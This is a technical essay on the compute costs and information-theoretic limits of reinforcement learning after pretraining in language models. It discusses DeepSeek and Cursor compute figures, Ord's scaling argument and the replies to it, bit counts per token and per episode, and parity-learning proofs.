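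Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that "post-training" used more compute than pretraining the base model. It gives no amounts for either stage. Post-training can include SFT, but RL probably used most of the compute, since Cursor also says that it scaled RL 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same base model.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the later model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code before RL, so if Cursor followed the same recipe, some of that 85% went into next-token prediction. Both models start from Kimi K2.5, which another company, Moonshot, had already pretrained and released. The 570% ratio therefore compares Cursor's spending with Moonshot's. A company that gets its base model for free can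 put almost its whole budget into later stages, so its ratio is weak evidence of how a company that also pays for pretraining would divide the money.

### Operations, GPU-hours and dollars

The same training run can have very different ratios in different units. GPU-hours depend on the number of operations and on utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

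RL typically uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. Pretraining text already exists, so a chip can process all its tokens in parallel, but in RL the model has to write its own text one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and SFT. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, a difference that can change which stage takes more GPU-hours. Suppose RL uses a tenth as many operations as pretraining, and pretraining runs at 25% utilization. RL then takes a quarter as many GPU-hours as pretraining if it runs at 10% utilization, but 25% more than pretraining if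 it runs at 2%.

DeepSeek's disclosures suggest that the lower range is closer to the truth, at least for R1-Zero. Soon after R1's release, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the operations in R1-Zero's RL run as

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times 37 \text{ billion parameters} \times 8$$

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each of those parameters requires eight operations per token, four to generate the token and four for the update. Epoch didn't know the number of attempts per step, so it used the figure of 65,536 from an earlier DeepSeek paper. With 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per attempt, Epoch estimated a total of 6.1 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth of the compute used for V3's pretraining, at a cost of around $1 million.

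The actual run had about 5.3 million attempts, a hundredth of Epoch's total. With that number and the same 4,000 tokens per attempt, the formula gives roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining. But R1-Zero used almost 4% as many GPU-hours as that pretraining, which implies a utilization of about 1%, compared with the 23% that Epoch calculates for V3's pretraining. R1-Zero's attempts may have averaged more than 4,000 tokens, but even at 10,000 the utilization would be only about 3%.

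Epoch's cost estimate for R1-Zero was only about five times DeepSeek's figure of $202,000, because two errors partly canceled out. Epoch assumed far too many attempts, but also that RL would use chips as fully as pretraining does. Outside estimates for closed models depend on similar guesses about batch sizes and episode lengths.

The ratio between the two stages is the same in dollars as in GPU-hours when both use chips at the same price, as in DeepSeek's accounts. The final training runs are a small part of what a laboratory spends on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of that spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. For OpenAI, that is about $500 million out of $5 billion, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

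DeepSeek's figures also leave out such work. The $5.6 million for V3 excludes earlier research and test runs. The $294,000 for R1 covers only H800 time, so it excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. Denain and Wu don't divide the experiments between pretraining and RL. A company could spend most of its experimental budget on RL and still report that RL made up only 5% of its final run.

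### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose with the compute used for RL in one chart and with inference compute in the other. Inference compute is what a model uses to answer, mainly by writing out longer reasoning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads each as covering a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

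Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first. If so, RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.

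A later chart, from the launch of o3, seems to confirm the slope. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, an average of about 15.5 points per increase.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one by Epoch, imply that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching the gain from one GPT model to the next would take six tenfold increases instead of three, or a millionfold increase in RL compute.

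Such inefficient scaling could still be worthwhile while RL was a small part of total training compute. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected one more low-cost tenfold increase at the leading laboratories.

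RL also raises the cost of running a model. Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' gains to longer reasoning (about 30 times longer in his example) and a smaller part to better answers at the same length. RL made the longer reasoning useful, but the developer pays for the extra compute each time someone uses the model.

### Replies to Ord

Ord suggests that the poor scaling fits with how little information RL provides per unit of compute, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides. A constant disadvantage of this kind wouldn't explain a shallow slope, however. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute C, and a second method wastes all but 1/k of its compute. Its score is

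$$S = a + b \log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b \log_{10} C$$

The waste lowers the second method's score by b log₁₀ k points at every level of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. If k is 10,000 and b is 15, the second method scores 60 points lower than the first at the same compute, and it still gains 15 points from the next tenfold increase.

RL's slope would be shallower only if its disadvantage grew as training continued, which may well happen. As a model masters its training problems, more groups of attempts succeed entirely and provide no gradient, and attempts also tend to get longer and use more compute. But this depends on the supply of problems and on the algorithm, both of which developers can improve. Whether Ord's measured slopes are right depends on the charts, not on the number of bits per episode.

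The charts are weak evidence, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. They have few data points and no numbers on the axes, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Small errors in reading a slope also cause large errors in the compute estimate, because the slope determines an exponent. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a 60-point gain takes 10,000 times as much compute. At 20 points per tenfold increase, it takes 1,000 times as much, and at 16.5, the slope Ord reads from the o1 chart, about 4,000 times.

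Epoch AI also expects the slope to have improved since o1 and o3. RL was then a small part of the training cost, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. Epoch cites an experiment in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would scale as well as inference does in Ord's charts, and his factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that the steeper slope would hold at their scale.

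Epoch agrees with Ord that where a model can already solve a task by reasoning longer, inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve, but it disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell threefold in eight months. Part of the fall may come from better pretraining or from distillation, so it is better evidence about the cost of using models than about the returns to RL.

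Cursor spent more on RL for Composer 1.5 than the model's pretraining cost, and it reports that performance on its internal programming benchmark kept improving after the twentyfold increase in RL. This does little to undermine Ord's argument, because the limit he describes depends on the absolute cost of training. A twentyfold increase is affordable for a specialized model, but at a laboratory that already spends as much on RL as on a frontier pretraining run, it would multiply total training costs by more than ten.

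### Controlled scaling curves

Researchers can measure the returns to RL directly by training models with known amounts of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this by measuring the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each, after every 100 training steps. It then fits an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

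R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The three invented methods below show why these parameters matter. All three start at a pass rate of 20% and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours. The second is ten times less efficient, so it reaches its halfway point at 100,000 GPU-hours. The third reaches its halfway point at 2,000 GPU-hours but has a ceiling of 50%.

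| GPU-hours | First method | Ten times less efficient | Faster, with a lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 23.6% | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 40.0% | 49.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 56.4% | 49.9% |

The second method reaches the same scores as the first one row later, as expected if it is less efficient by a constant factor. The third looks best up to 10,000 hours but is well behind the first at 100,000. For the first method, a tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top. A slope like Ord's describes one part of such a curve, and Ord presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve.

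It is less clear whether the ceiling matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at amounts of compute that most RL runs never reach. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The straight line can't continue forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. But if both laws fit equally well, a developer can't use data from the early part of a run to work out how close the ceiling is.

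These fits also give reliable predictions only over a short range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, predictions are reliable up to twice the compute of the fitted data for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning, where training is noisier. Ord's conclusion requires extrapolating over several tenfold increases in compute. The test problems in the 2025 study are the same kind as the training problems, so its curves show how well a model learns a type of problem and provide little evidence about its other abilities.

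The results of RL depend on the self-supervised training that comes before it. For the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining on code, then put each through a short SFT stage and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. This supports using mid-training to prepare a model for RL, but three versions of one model don't establish a general law. Because the number of RL steps was fixed, the experiment also can't show whether better prediction raises the highest reward a model can reach or only helps it improve faster.

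AIME mostly measures reasoning, where RL has had its clearest gains. A comparison of RL and pretraining based on a test of facts would presumably favor pretraining far more. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* surpasses the previous best open model on mathematics and code problems when it reasons at length, but it remains far behind the larger V4 model on factual knowledge. DeepSeek expected this gap because a model with more parameters retains more knowledge from pretraining.

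### Why spending is not learning

A training run uses about the same amount of compute whether or not the model learns anything from it. In Epoch's formula, half of the operations in RL go to generating text. The developer has to run these operations even when a group of attempts provides no gradient. Pretraining also wastes compute, since a token that the model already predicts with 99% confidence takes as much compute to process as one it predicts poorly.

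R1-Zero also improved unevenly over its training run. On MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, it soon reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easier levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% over the run. Late in training, attempts at easy problems would have used as much compute per token as any others, but DeepSeek had little left to gain from them.

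Small amounts of compute can also change a model a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made models more helpful to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in model size did, although the RL run took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Helpfulness here means how much people preferred the answers, which can improve without the model learning anything new.

The compute needed to train an ability also depends on whether another model has already learned it. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero and part of another 41,000 on the first RL stage of R1. It then taught the results to a fresh copy of V3-Base with two or three passes through about 800,000 examples. Those passes would take around 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours at the rate of V3's pretraining, which was 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Similarly, models that learned by SFT from the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2's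 specialists performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. In both cases, finding good answers took much more compute than teaching them to another model.

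## Bits of information per token and per episode

Ord attributed RL's poor scaling to models getting far less information per unit of compute from rewards than from text. The argument is older than large language models. For decades, researchers have compared the number of bits in a training signal with the number of connections a network has to set, and have consistently found that prediction provides more bits than reward. The arithmetic behind the usual figures is mostly sound, but nearly all the figures are upper limits, and some are for photographs or video, where one training example is far larger than a token.

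### Hinton's connections and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton made an early version of this argument about how children learn to see. A mother who says "that's a dog" gives her child very little information, perhaps one bit per second. The visual system has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a person lives for very roughly 10⁹ seconds (32 years). At one bit per second, a lifetime of labels provides one bit for every 100,000 connections. Hinton concluded that the brain needs more like 10⁵ bits per second, and that only sensory input can supply that much.

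People usually date Hinton's remark to 1996, but the date is second-hand. Murphy's 2012 textbook, *Machine Learning*, takes the quotation from a magazine article, *Neural Networks Show New Promise for Machine Vision* (Gorder, 2006). NYU's lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning* also give 1996, without a source. Hinton later repeated the argument in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates to November 2014. In the copy preserved in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he speaks of 10⁵ "dimensions of constraint" per second instead of bits.

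Hinton was comparing sensory input with labels, and he didn't mention rewards. He also assumed that a network needs about one bit of data per connection, which is too strict. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image classifier, includes a similar calculation, which the NYU slides reproduce. A label chosen from 1,000 classes provides about 10 bits, which AlexNet's developers considered too little to set 60 million parameters without serious overfitting. Across about 1.28 million images, the labels provide roughly 0.2 bits per parameter. The developers added cropped and mirrored copies of the images, which carry no new label information, and the network worked very well. According to the slides, interest in unsupervised learning then declined because networks trained on labels alone did so well.

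Hinton (2006) points out in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* that the label on a training example provides at most the logarithm of the number of classes. For handwritten digits, this is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels provide at most about 200,000 bits. He trained three layers of a network on the images alone, then adjusted it gently using the labels. Its error rate was about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published network trained on labels from the start. By his account, the images determined most of what the network detected, and the labels changed it only slightly.

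### LeCun's cake and the ImageNet count

By 2016, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, was comparing intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. His lecture slides *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019) assign a number of bits to each part and replace "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".

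| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised | Icing | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised | Sponge | Millions of bits |

LeCun's figure for self-supervised learning doesn't apply to text. His example is a machine that predicts the next frames of a video, and each frame contains many pixels. A language model predicts one token out of about 100,000, which provides at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. In LeCun's table, that is near the bottom of the range for supervised learning. At 3 bits per token, a language model would have to read about 330,000 tokens, or several books, to receive a million bits.

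Graves and Ranzato (2018), in *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, a conference tutorial, compare labels with inputs for one dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. If all labels are equally common, they contain

$$1.28 \times 10^6 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 12.8 \text{ million bits}$$

An uncompressed photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, with three colors and 8 bits for each, takes up 393,216 bits. The whole set takes up about 500 billion, some 39,000 times as many as the labels. But neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a model that had learned this could encode the photographs in far fewer bits than the uncompressed files use.

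### Counts for language models

Toby Ord published the best-known estimate for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025). He counts the bits a model could learn from each token it processes.

| Signal | How Ord gets the figure | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text, untrained model | Logarithm of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 | 16 |
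| Text, model that knows only token frequencies | Average surprisal given those frequencies | 11 |
| Text, well into pretraining | Remaining surprisal | 3 |
| Reward, episode of 10,000 tokens | One bit per episode | 0.0001 |
| Reward, episode of 1,000,000 tokens | One bit per episode | 0.000001 |

Ord takes the episode lengths from published usage. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version about 23,000. For agents, he uses tests by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including text it read, and Ord guesses that a million tokens of output would be typical. With text at 3 bits per token, the gap is a factor of between 30,000 and 3 million. Ord summarizes it as 1,000 to 1,000,000 and expects it to widen as developers train models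 on longer tasks.

Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has 10¹² parameters, about 30 bits of storage for each, and 10¹³ training tokens. This gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weak support because OpenAI hasn't published either count, and storing each parameter in 16 bits would halve the result. Ord suspects that the agreement comes from two inefficiencies of similar size, one in learning from the text and one in storing what the model learns.

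John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab counted bits per training run to predict how few parameters RL needs to change. In one experiment, they trained a model on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. At the same rate, R1-Zero's run of about 5.3 million attempts comes to about 5.3 million bits.

Both totals are only approximate, even as upper limits. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to correctness and format, so an attempt could receive one of three scores, and the limit is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The format score probably added little, since a model that has learned a format almost always gets it right. *sft v rl* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argues for a lower limit, in which the information from a group of K attempts grows only with the logarithm of K. If only the number of successes mattered, a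 group of 32 attempts would have 33 possible outcomes and provide at most about 5 bits. But training also depends on which attempts succeeded, so one bit per attempt is the safer limit.

The same method gives an upper limit on the information in human feedback. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. There are 24 ways to order four answers (4.6 bits) and 362,880 ways to order nine (18.5 bits), so the rankings contain at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, depending on how many answers were ranked per prompt. The 256,000 RL episodes add no human judgment, because the reward model had already finished learning from people. Much of the information also reflects personal taste. If two contractors agree on 73% of comparisons, their verdicts share only about 0.16 bits per comparison.

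### Pass rates

All of these limits assume that a pass/fail result is worth a full bit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shows how far the value depends on the pass rate, p, the probability that the model answers correctly. Supervised learning reveals the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. RL reveals only whether the model's own answer was right, which provides on average at most the binary entropy:

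$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), a success provides 6.6 bits, while a failure provides only 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Bits from a pass/fail result | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
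| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 100,000 |

An untrained model would have a pass rate of about 1/100,000 on a one-token answer. At that rate, seeing the right answer provides, on average, roughly 90,000 times as much information as being told whether the model's own answer was correct. This gap is separate from the compute needed to generate long episodes, and Patel multiplies the two.

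On average, the right answer provides at least as much information as RL's pass/fail signal, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a guess passes. The top row appears to show the opposite, and Patel accepts that RL is better in this range, but the middle columns measure different things. The figure for the right answer is the surprisal when the model's most likely answer is correct, while H(p) is an average over successes and failures. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and these probabilities are accurate. Learning the answer provides 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, an average of 0.47, which equals H(0.9). With more than two possible answers, the right answer usually provides more information than the pass/fail signal.

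The H(p) limit also applies only when a model's confidence matches its success rate. In the earlier four-word example, learning that "cup" was wrong provided a full bit, even though the model had only a 5% chance of guessing the correct word, "vase". The model was overconfident about "cup", so the failure was more surprising than the pass rate implies.

The bottom row shows how badly RL works unless the base model already succeeds sometimes. With a pass rate of 1/100,000 and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model would write about a billion tokens before its first success. Only about one in 200 of R1-Zero's steps, each with 512 attempts, would include a success. The other steps would provide almost nothing to learn from, and a single lucky attempt would cause a large and unreliable update. With a pass rate of 1%, more than 99% of steps would include a success. Longer answers make the problem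 far worse. An untrained model's chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The next section gives formal proofs of such limits.

Patel describes several ways to keep the pass rate in a useful range. Pretraining and letting the model reason for longer both raise it. A developer can also order the problems so that they get harder as the model improves. He says this ordering is often essential in RL but not especially helpful in pretraining. In games, a model can play an opponent of similar strength, so that it wins about half the time.

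Patel also argues that RL is competitive for only a tiny part of training. He assumes, citing scaling laws, that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute. But the usual scaling laws describe the average surprisal, which falls by a fixed percentage each time compute grows by a fixed factor. Improving the pass rate from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 reduces the surprisal by a fifth, while improving it from 1/100 to 1/10 halves the surprisal, so the later improvement needs a much larger increase in compute. If a task follows such a curve, most of the compute goes into the range where the pass rate is already high. This doesn't change the table, but Patel's view that RL is useful only in a brief period at the end of training is too pessimistic.

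### A total for one model

DeepSeek's accounts make it possible to compare the two signals for a single model. V3-Base's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours at 180,000 per trillion tokens, so it covered 14.8 trillion tokens. At Ord's 3 bits per token and Schulman's one bit per episode, the ratio of pretraining to R1-Zero's RL run is

$$\frac{14.8 \times 10^{12} \times 3}{5.3 \times 10^{6}} \approx 8 \text{ million}$$

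Pretraining could have provided up to about 5.6 terabytes of information, and the RL run up to about 0.7 megabytes. These limits are calculated, and nobody has measured how many bits the model learned in either stage.

The gap is smaller per GPU-hour, because the RL run was shorter. Pretraining offered about 17 million bits per GPU-hour and the RL run about 53, a ratio of roughly 320,000 to 1. Yet the RL run raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold. Either these limits are a poor measure of what a model learns, or a small number of bits can make a large difference.

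### Bits offered and bits learned

Some text remains unpredictable however good the model is. Patel's example is the prompt "Bob's favorite color is". If there are eight equally popular colors, the next token has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a model can reduce this only by memorizing facts about Bob. Training on that token teaches the model nothing new about other people's favorite colors. An unknown share of Ord's 3 bits per token is noise of this kind, and that share grows during pretraining because the model learns the predictable part first.

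A network may also be too small to store all the information in its training data. Graves and Ranzato note that an image network with about 30 million weights can memorize randomly assigned ImageNet labels, and ask whether it could memorize random pixels. At 32 bits per weight, the network can store 960 million bits, which is more than enough for the labels but only about 1/500 of what the pixels would require.

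Ord acknowledges that his figures are ceilings, but he has a good reply to this objection. For a model to learn as much per token from RL on million-token episodes as from pretraining, it would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens in pretraining. A model of the size he assumes for GPT-4 would then have learned less than one bit per 100,000 parameters, or about 10 million bits in all. That is around a megabyte, far too little to hold the facts such a model can recite. Models therefore almost certainly learn more bits per token from pretraining than from RL on episodes this long, but the ratio of the ceilings doesn't establish how many times more.

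Rewards are noisy too. A model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck, and the result still counts as up to one bit. The maximum information per result also falls towards the end of a run. At the 90–95% accuracy that R1-Zero reached on the easier MATH problems, it is between 0.3 and 0.5 bits.

### Richer rewards

Pass/fail scoring limits each episode to one bit, but developers can score attempts in more detail. If a programming task has ten unit tests, the number passed can take 11 values, which provides up to 3.5 bits. Recording which tests passed provides up to 10 bits. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide up to 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even if partial credit provides 10 bits per 10,000-token episode, that is only 0.001 bits per token, three thousand times less than text provides.

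Feedback on every token closes much more of the gap. *sft v rl* notes that token-level rewards, such as the teacher's grades in on-policy distillation, raise the ceiling on information per episode in proportion to the episode's length. A reader commenting on Patel's essay makes a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned to predict an improved player's probabilities for every possible move. The reader estimates that this provided hundreds of bits per game.

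In both cases, something other than the final result supplies the extra information. On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already performs well, and AlphaGo's improved player came from a search through future positions that used a lot of computation. Without such a teacher or search, a developer can train a model to score intermediate steps, but Patel cites DeepSeek's experience with R1 as evidence that such scores are hard to make useful for language models. Feedback on every token therefore helps only with tasks where a good source of it exists. On a task that no model can yet do, the final result may be the only feedback available.

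An episode can also contain information that the reward leaves out. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from running a company that fails, with very little of it coming from the fact that it failed. Similarly, an AI agent may read error messages and documentation containing thousands of bits. The policy gradient makes no direct use of them, because it changes only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, in proportion to the final score. The one-bit ceiling applies to this method, and a different one could extract more from the same episode.

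### What a bit is worth

Counting bits gives equal weight to the name of a country's capital and the exact wording of a hasty online comment, to use Ord's example. Graves and Ranzato illustrate the problem with ImageNet. Telling an image generator what to show greatly changes the picture it produces, but knowing the label makes the actual pixels more predictable by only about 10 bits, out of the 393,216 in the uncompressed file. A model trained to predict pixels therefore barely improves on its training objective by learning what a picture shows. Most of its improvement comes from details such as the correlation between neighboring pixels, just as most of a text model's comes from common word sequences.

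Patel gives two reasons why the bits a model learns from RL are more useful for practical tasks. Internet text relates only indirectly to useful work, whereas a reward can measure the work itself. Even when the text contains instructions for a task, it rarely includes the reasoning someone used to notice and correct their mistakes.

Another reason, Morris and colleagues argue, is that rewards separate signal from noise over repeated samples. By their account, k attempts at one prompt provide at most k × H(R) bits of useful information, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward, or at most k bits with pass/fail scoring.

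Over many attempts, those few bits help distinguish behaviors that affect success from those that don't. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Half of the attempts also open with the word "Sure", which makes no difference. In 16 attempts, chance alone typically changes the gap between two groups of eight by about 25 points, enough to hide the 20-point benefit of checking. In 1,600 attempts, chance changes the gap by only about 2.5 points, so the benefit of checking stands out, while the gap for "Sure" stays close to zero.

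Suppose a tutor always checks the arithmetic and always opens with "Sure". SFT on the tutor's answers would teach a model both habits, while RL that rewards correct answers would mainly reinforce the checking. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that RL can therefore work with much smaller changes to a model, and their experiments with tiny adapters suggest the same.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* extends the argument from SFT to pretraining. It argues that text often contains the information needed for a task, but that this information makes up a small part of an update that also serves thousands of unrelated predictions. It argues that SFT on a model's own correct answers does worse than RL for the same reason. The loss covers every token, so the few that determine success have little effect on the update.

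That last explanation is doubtful, because simple policy gradient methods also treat every token in an episode alike. They separate signal from noise by comparing many episodes. If a developer samples answers to one prompt and runs SFT on the correct ones, the first update points, on average, in the same direction as a policy gradient with no baseline. RL's advantage over this kind of SFT must come from something else, such as using the incorrect answers or generating new answers after every update. The explanation is more plausible when the SFT answers come from another author, whose habits differ from the model's.

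A reward is also only as informative as the test behind it. Patel observes that models which excel at programming competitions still leave obvious bugs in large projects. He suggests that a general method and a shortcut that happens to fit the problem get the same reward, since both pass the test. If the model tries the shortcut more often, RL makes it even more common. In the arithmetic example, a correct guess would earn as much reward as working out the answer.

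### Few bits and fast learning

The essay accepts Ord's count but still calls RL far more sample-efficient than pretraining. The two claims are compatible because "efficient" means something different in each. Ord counts the bits available per token or unit of compute, while the essay counts the training steps a model needs to improve at a particular task. According to the essay, RL often produces large gains in a few hundred steps and sometimes in ten.

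However, ten steps can be a lot of training. In R1-Zero's run, ten steps contained 5,120 attempts, or about 20 million tokens at 4,000 tokens per attempt. The comparison with pretraining is also uneven, because a pretraining step slightly improves predictions on every subject, while an RL step concentrates on the tasks the developer chose. The essay includes no matched experiment and calls its own theory speculative.

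Its main explanation is nevertheless plausible: a good base model needs only a small change. KL divergence gives a minimum size for that change. If a model's pass rate on a problem rises from 15.6% to 77.9%, as R1-Zero's score on AIME did, its distribution over answers must move by at least

$$0.779 \log_2 \frac{0.779}{0.156} + 0.221 \log_2 \frac{0.221}{0.844} \approx 1.4 \text{ bits}$$

A single habit, such as checking the arithmetic, can produce a change like this on many problems at once, so the model doesn't have to learn a separate 1.4 bits for each. An untrained model would have to learn far more, including the language, the notation and the mathematics, from the same limited feedback.

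RL is much slower when a model starts without pretraining. LeCun's 2019 slides report that a program learning 57 Atari games needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes, and that a Go program played 20 million games against itself. These systems had to learn from rewards how to interpret the screen or the board as well as how to win. The slow learning that led LeCun to call RL the cherry on the cake was mostly of this kind, so it is poor evidence about RL on a pretrained language model.

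The essay also compares RL to reducing the size of the updates late in pretraining, which often makes the loss drop quickly even though the type of text stays the same. Smaller updates average out more of the noise, so the model can learn finer distinctions. RL would do something similar for one type of task by removing the noise from unrelated predictions. If so, quick gains from RL would be narrow and would depend on what pretraining had already prepared the model to learn.

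Ord also thinks the shortage of bits limits the breadth of what RL teaches, but not the depth. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that OpenAI didn't know about when it released them. Ord predicts that such surprises will become rarer as developers rely more on RL. This prediction assumes that the range of training tasks stays narrow. Developers can widen it, but each new kind of task needs its own problems and its own way of checking the results.

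## Proofs about reinforcement learning after pretraining

Counting bits gives an upper bound on what a model can learn from each kind of feedback, but it doesn't explain why a small amount of RL improves a model so much after extensive pretraining. Since 2025, several groups have proved results about RL after pretraining, using models simple enough to analyze. In most of these results, how much training RL needs depends on how often the base model already produces a good answer.

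### Parity with few worked answers

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on text that gives the parity in two ways. A short answer gives only the result, while a worked answer gives the running parity after each bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the short answer is "odd" and the worked answer is "odd, odd, even, odd".

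Worked answers are easy to learn because each step depends only on the previous step and one new bit. Learning from short answers is very hard because the result depends on every bit at once. Someone who knows 49 of 50 bits still has a 50% chance of guessing the parity wrong, so a network gains nothing by using only some of the bits. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity from short answers. A small transformer could represent the one-step solution, so the obstacle is the number of examples, not the size of the model.

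In one experiment with 50 bits, a quarter of the training answers included intermediate steps. After about 13 million sequences of next-token prediction, the model's most likely answer was still short and was right half the time. RL then raised accuracy to 100% after a small number of further sequences, and the answers grew from one token to 50. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction alone eventually succeeded.

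Next-token prediction had already taught the model the step-by-step method. A model minimizes the next-token loss by matching the proportions in its training text, so if a share p of the answers are worked step by step, it learns to write a worked answer with probability p. These answers are correct. The rest of the time it writes a short answer, which is a guess that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampling is therefore p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% when p is a quarter.

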